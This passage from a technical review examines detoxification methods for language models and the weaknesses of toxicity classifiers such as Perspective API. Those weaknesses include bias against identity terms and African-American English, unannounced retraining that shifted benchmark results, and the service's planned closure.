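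The gains were smaller for Qwen2-VL, a model that describes images. On captions for a set of hateful memes, its toxicity figure fell from 0.249 to 0.188 with LTLA, but asking the model to avoid offensive language had already lowered it to 0.224.

### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

All of these methods judge text before it is finished. Saglam and Kalogerias avoid this problem by scoring complete continuations. Their method, TIDE, leaves decoding unchanged and instead changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model.

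TIDE first generates a continuation and gets its toxicity score. It then adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a new continuation for each change and checks how the score moves. If $X$ stands for the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity of the continuation they produce, $U_i$ for a random change and μ for its size, the estimated direction of rising toxicity is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

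The method steps repeatedly in the opposite direction until the score drops below 0.5. A limit on the angle between the old and new embeddings stops them from moving too far. In every trial, the token closest to each adjusted embedding was still the original one, so the prompt reads the same although the model receives slightly different numbers.

On the challenging prompts, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.156 and raised its perplexity from 4.13 to 5.53. RAD lowered average maximum toxicity only to 0.209 at almost the same perplexity. TIDE also lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 0.639 to 0.003. The 0.003 is low partly because TIDE keeps going until the classifier used to grade the output scores it below 0.5. When Detoxify graded the output instead, TIDE still did better than the other methods at similar perplexity.

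The method is slow because every step needs many complete continuations. With 16 random changes, the number used for Llama 3.1 8B, three rounds take 51 continuations. TIDE can generate each round's continuations in parallel, but it still takes up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. A service could instead return the least toxic of these continuations, but Saglam and Kalogerias don't include that comparison in their main results. Choosing the least toxic one would probably matter little at their temperature of 0.1, where repeated samples are nearly identical, but more at ordinary temperatures.

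## What the toxicity classifier gets wrong

Most toxicity figures for re-ranking come from Perspective API or from Detoxify, which was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. These figures may fall because the model is producing less abuse or because it is avoiding harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic, and the figures alone don't show which.

### What the score measures

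Perspective API's score reflects how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily more severely toxic than one that scores 0.5.

That confidence also depends on an artificial mix of texts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalizes the scores against a collection in which half the texts are toxic. If the scores are accurate for that mix, a score of 0.5 is equally likely for toxic and harmless texts. So if only 3% of a model's outputs are toxic, a text that scores 0.5 would still have a 3% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 would have a 22% chance.

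The classifier receives only the text, with no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues list the usual consequences: it flags replies that argue against hate speech, flags slurs that a group has reclaimed, and misses hate that depends on background knowledge.

Perspective API may also miss toxicity late in a long text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that it scores only the first 501 characters (roughly 120 English tokens), a limit missing from its documentation. Xu and colleagues generated up to 200 tokens per prompt, so the ends of their longer texts may have gone unscored. In the 1,000-token test of LTLA, almost nine-tenths of each text would have gone unscored, unless the researchers scored the texts in pieces. This could help explain why untreated GPT-2 looked no more toxic in that test than on short texts.

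Welbl and colleagues note that the usual 20-token continuations often give too little context to judge their toxicity, and that stopping after a fixed number of tokens can cut a harmless word down to "ass".

### One classifier in three roles

A toxicity classifier can be used to choose the toxic prompts or training text, to help set the control strength, and to grade the output. Self-detoxification used Perspective API to choose the toxic prompts, which indirectly determined the toxic model's training text, and to grade the re-ranked output.

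Liu and colleagues used Perspective API both to tune DExperts and to evaluate it. They set α to 2 after weighing fluency against toxicity as measured by Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues also list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective API's labels, but Liu and colleagues describe their training labels as human. Human labels are only a partial safeguard, because the comments came from Jigsaw, whose annotation scheme also shaped Perspective API. Checking results with Detoxify has the same weakness.

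To see how a shared error can look like success, suppose a base model writes 1,000 texts. Thirty are abusive, 20 are harmless mentions of gay people, and the classifier flags all 50. Two detoxification methods then give these results:

| | Abusive texts | Harmless mentions | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 20 | 5.0% |
| Method A | 15 | 20 | 3.5% |
| Method B | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |

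The classifier ranks method B first, although B leaves more abuse than A and never mentions gay people. A toxic model is likely to behave like method B if the same classifier chose its training text, because that text would include harmless mentions of gay people as examples of toxicity.

Tuning can make this worse because the toxicity score keeps improving as long as raising the control strength removes more harmless mentions of gay people. The researcher may therefore choose a stronger setting than is needed to remove abuse. Perplexity and Distinct-n don't detect the problem, since text that never mentions gay people can still be fluent and varied.

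### Fewer mentions of minority groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) warned that detoxified models avoid words such as "gay" and "Muslim". The self-detoxification paper, written by a different team, used the word list from that study to check its own output. The table gives the reported share of outputs containing at least one listed word.

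| Method | Writing prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.030% | 0.151% |
| PPLM | 0.000% | 0.048% |
| Self-detoxification | 0.014% | 0.082% |

Self-detoxification cut mentions of identity words by 53% on the writing prompts and 46% on the toxic ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the misleading link between toxicity labels and these words.

The percent signs may be a mistake, because there were 5,000 outputs for each set of prompts and 0.014% of 5,000 is less than one. If the figures are plain fractions, those for the writing prompts would mean 150 outputs from GPT-2 and 70 from self-detoxification, which is more plausible and too large a difference to be chance. If the percentages are right and refer to outputs, the comparison on the writing prompts involves only one or two texts.

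A word count also can't distinguish abuse from neutral mentions. Some of the mentions lost after toxic prompts were probably attacks on the group, which the method is supposed to remove. The drop on the writing prompts is harder to justify this way.

PPLM reduced mentions of groups more than self-detoxification did, while removing less toxicity. But its output was very repetitive, and text with few different words will mention fewer groups regardless of how the method handles toxicity.

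The table also suggests why re-ranking has this effect. The toxic model was trained on GPT-2's continuations of toxic prompts, which mentioned minority groups five times as often as its continuations of writing prompts did. The toxic model therefore learned that words for these groups are common, and it is likely to give them a higher probability than the base model does, even in a harmless sentence.

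Suppose the toxic model makes "Muslim" three times as likely as the base model does, the same ratio as for the insult in the four-candidate example. The subtraction rule with $c$ = 5 would then remove the word. If only 5% of texts with this prefix are toxic, most of the text the rule suppresses would be ordinary text about Muslims.

More accurate labels would solve only part of the problem. Xu, Pathak and colleagues distinguish two causes:

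- Annotators wrongly label some harmless text as toxic, especially when it is in a dialect they don't know.
- Much real abuse targets minority groups, so words for these groups are common in toxic text even when every label is correct.

A non-toxic expert doesn't automatically help with the second cause. It cancels only what toxic and non-toxic comments share, and toxic comments use identity words more often. For the expert to help, its training comments would have to mention each group about as often as the toxic comments do. Liu and colleagues don't describe balancing the comments this way.

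### Dialect

Xu, Pathak and colleagues also tested how detoxification affects African-American English. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and generating ten texts and keeping the least toxic. None of these re-ranks tokens with a toxic model, but GeDi is close because it uses a second language model to reweight each possible next token. The training comments came from the same Jigsaw collection that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts, so DExperts likely has similar biases.

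The main test measured the steered model's perplexity on existing tweets. High perplexity means the model would be unlikely to write such a tweet, not that the tweet is badly written. The tweets came in pairs, one in African-American English and an equivalent in White-Aligned English (the paper's term). A separate set mentioned minority identities.

PPLM raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-Aligned English and 4.3 for those with identity mentions. For GeDi, the gap between dialects grew with control strength. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong steering.

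These extreme ratios are weak evidence of how GeDi would behave at a sensible setting. At the default strength, its perplexity was nearly infinite, and the main comparison used one-hundredth of that strength. But the gap between dialects widened with control strength for every method where the researchers could measure it, which is a reason to expect a large α or $c$ to widen it too.

Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those from ordinary GPT-2. The detoxified models were worse at staying on topic when the prompt was in African-American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for topicality half as often on these prompts as on those in White-Aligned English.

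The tests may understate the bias. Xu, Pathak and colleagues used Perspective API to remove toxic tweets before measuring perplexity on harmless ones. Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, so it may also have removed some of the harmless tweets most at risk of suppression.

They conclude that detoxified models also get worse at understanding the dialect, which could push its speakers to write differently to get useful answers. This conclusion applies only partly to re-ranking, which doesn't change how the base model reads the prompt. But the toxic model influences every word of the reply, so the reply could still drift away from the user's topic or dialect.

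### Human ratings and classifier scores

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with human judgments before and after detoxification. They started from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and tried three methods, alone and in combination: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the output with a separate classifier, and PPLM. The strongest combinations lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

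At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per setting. The researchers deliberately sampled many texts with high classifier scores, then reweighted the ratings to correct for this. On average, human ratings fell along with the classifier's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity.

The classifier's scores were much less reliable for individual texts that it still rated as very toxic. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, the share that people also found toxic fell as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false positives, and many contained identity words. With the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

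When detoxification makes abusive texts rarer, a larger share of the texts the classifier flags are harmless, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 300 are abusive, and the classifier catches 80% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 240 abusive texts and 97 harmless ones. If detoxification reduces the number of abusive texts to 20, the classifier flags 16 of them and still flags about 100 harmless ones, so about six out of seven flagged texts are now harmless.

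Once a toxicity score is very low, the easiest way to improve it is to remove harmless text. Small differences between very low scores, such as TRACE's toxicity probability of 0.016 and LTLA's 0.015, are therefore not evidence that readers would find one method's output less toxic.

In the same study, Welbl and colleagues found a case where the classifier and people disagreed about dialect. They had the original model and the one trained on the most strictly filtered data continue tweets in each dialect. The first two rows of the table give Perspective API's toxicity probability over 25 continuations, and the last two give the average human rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

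| Measure and model | African-American English | White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, original | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective API, filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, original | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The classifier scored both models' text as more toxic after prompts in African-American English. Human raters found no clear difference, but they rated only 100 texts per cell, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a small difference.

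Human toxicity ratings are also imperfect. The annotators' agreement was only fair (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their instructions didn't prompt them to consider the dialect or race of the people who might use a term, although earlier research had suggested this as a way to reduce racial bias in such ratings.

Average prediction quality can hide a bias almost completely. Welbl and colleagues prove this for methods that generate whole texts and reject some of them. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

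$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

per token. A filter that accepted only one in 100 of the 100-token texts about some group would therefore raise the loss on those texts by at most 0.046, compared with an average loss of about 2.4. The proof doesn't cover re-ranking, but it shows why researchers need to count identity mentions directly.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained the classifier behind Perspective API several times. Users couldn't choose an older version, and Jigsaw said it couldn't announce every update. The same text could therefore get a different score a year later.

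In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the change by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had moved the other way.

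Many of the changes were corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the prompts with the largest increases contained obscenities, often inside a longer or misspelled word.

The older errors matter for self-detoxification, because some of the high-scoring prompts that Xu and colleagues selected may have been sentences like these.

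Retraining the classifier did not lower every method's score in proportion, so it changed how the methods compared. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of six models and methods, including DExperts. For the method of Yang and colleagues, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 only months after publication. Yet relative to the other methods, it looked more toxic than before, and further training on non-toxic text (DAPT) looked less toxic. Yang and colleagues had compared their new scores with baseline scores copied from the DExperts paper.

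Rankings of ordinary models changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the toxicity test in HELM, a public benchmark that covered 37 models and was then about six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Rescoring only the model's output can introduce an error. If researchers keep the old labels for the prompts, the "toxic" group still includes the mislabeled prompts about arthropods and the football club, so models seem to handle toxic prompts better than they do. In the rescored results, toxicity on toxic prompts rose once the prompts were relabeled too.

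LTLA's results table, published in 2026, seems to mix old and new scores. Here are some of its toxicity probabilities for GPT-2 Large next to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021.

| Method | DExperts paper (2021) | LTLA paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.128 |

In the 2026 column, Yidou-Weng and colleagues probably copied the four detoxification results from the older paper and ran untreated GPT-2 again. Those four rows match the older paper's to the last digit, including their perplexities, while untreated GPT-2 has a slightly different perplexity (25.57 instead of 25.45). Taken literally, the column would mean that training GPT-2 on non-toxic text makes it more toxic and that PPLM doubles its toxicity.

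The paper gives no scoring dates, so a change in Perspective API is an inference, and a different sample of prompts could also have contributed to the difference. But Niu and colleagues measured 0.400 for the same model in 2024, which is between the two figures, as expected if the classifier gradually became more lenient.

This affects how much better LTLA seems to be than DExperts. In the table, DExperts' toxicity probability of 0.128 is 8.5 times LTLA's 0.015. When each method is compared with the untreated score from its own paper, DExperts leaves 25% of the original toxicity probability and LTLA leaves 6%, a ratio of about 4. This second comparison is still approximate, because retraining didn't change all scores in proportion.

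Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the generated texts with the date of scoring, and rescore earlier methods' texts before comparing them with new ones. *Goodtriever* (2023), which detoxifies text by looking up similar toxic and non-toxic examples, followed this advice for four earlier methods. It also reports a toxicity probability of 0.03 for a version of DExperts trained on *Goodtriever*'s data, compared with the original figure of 0.128. The different training data may account for part of the gap, but copying the old number would have made DExperts look much worse.

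### After Perspective API closes

Rescoring with Perspective API will be impossible after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no help with moving to another service. Many researchers lost the chance to rescore large collections well before the closing date, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026.

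The loss affects far more than detoxification. Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 83 used Perspective API as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued the service.

Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 data sets between May and August 2026 to preserve some of the classifier's behavior, and released the results for 5.9 million texts. The data sets include RealToxicityPrompts and WritingPrompts, the sources of the two prompt sets in the self-detoxification experiments. The release contains record identifiers, scores and the time of each query, but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original data sets.

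Researchers could use these scores to select toxic prompts again by the classifier's 2026 standard, or to test how closely a new classifier agrees with Perspective API. They can't use them to grade a continuation that a model generates in 2027. Repeating any re-ranking experiment will produce new text, so even a perfect replication can't reproduce the published toxicity figures.

Liu and colleagues released their generated texts, so other researchers can rescore both DExperts and its baselines with a new classifier. The self-detoxification paper doesn't mention releasing its texts, so checking its main result this way would mean retraining the toxic model and generating new output with and without re-ranking.

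No existing classifier is a straightforward replacement for Perspective API. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent, and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective API did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, so researchers can keep using the same version, but their definition of harm comes from a written prompt, and changing the prompt can change the results. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with open weights and a fixed version.
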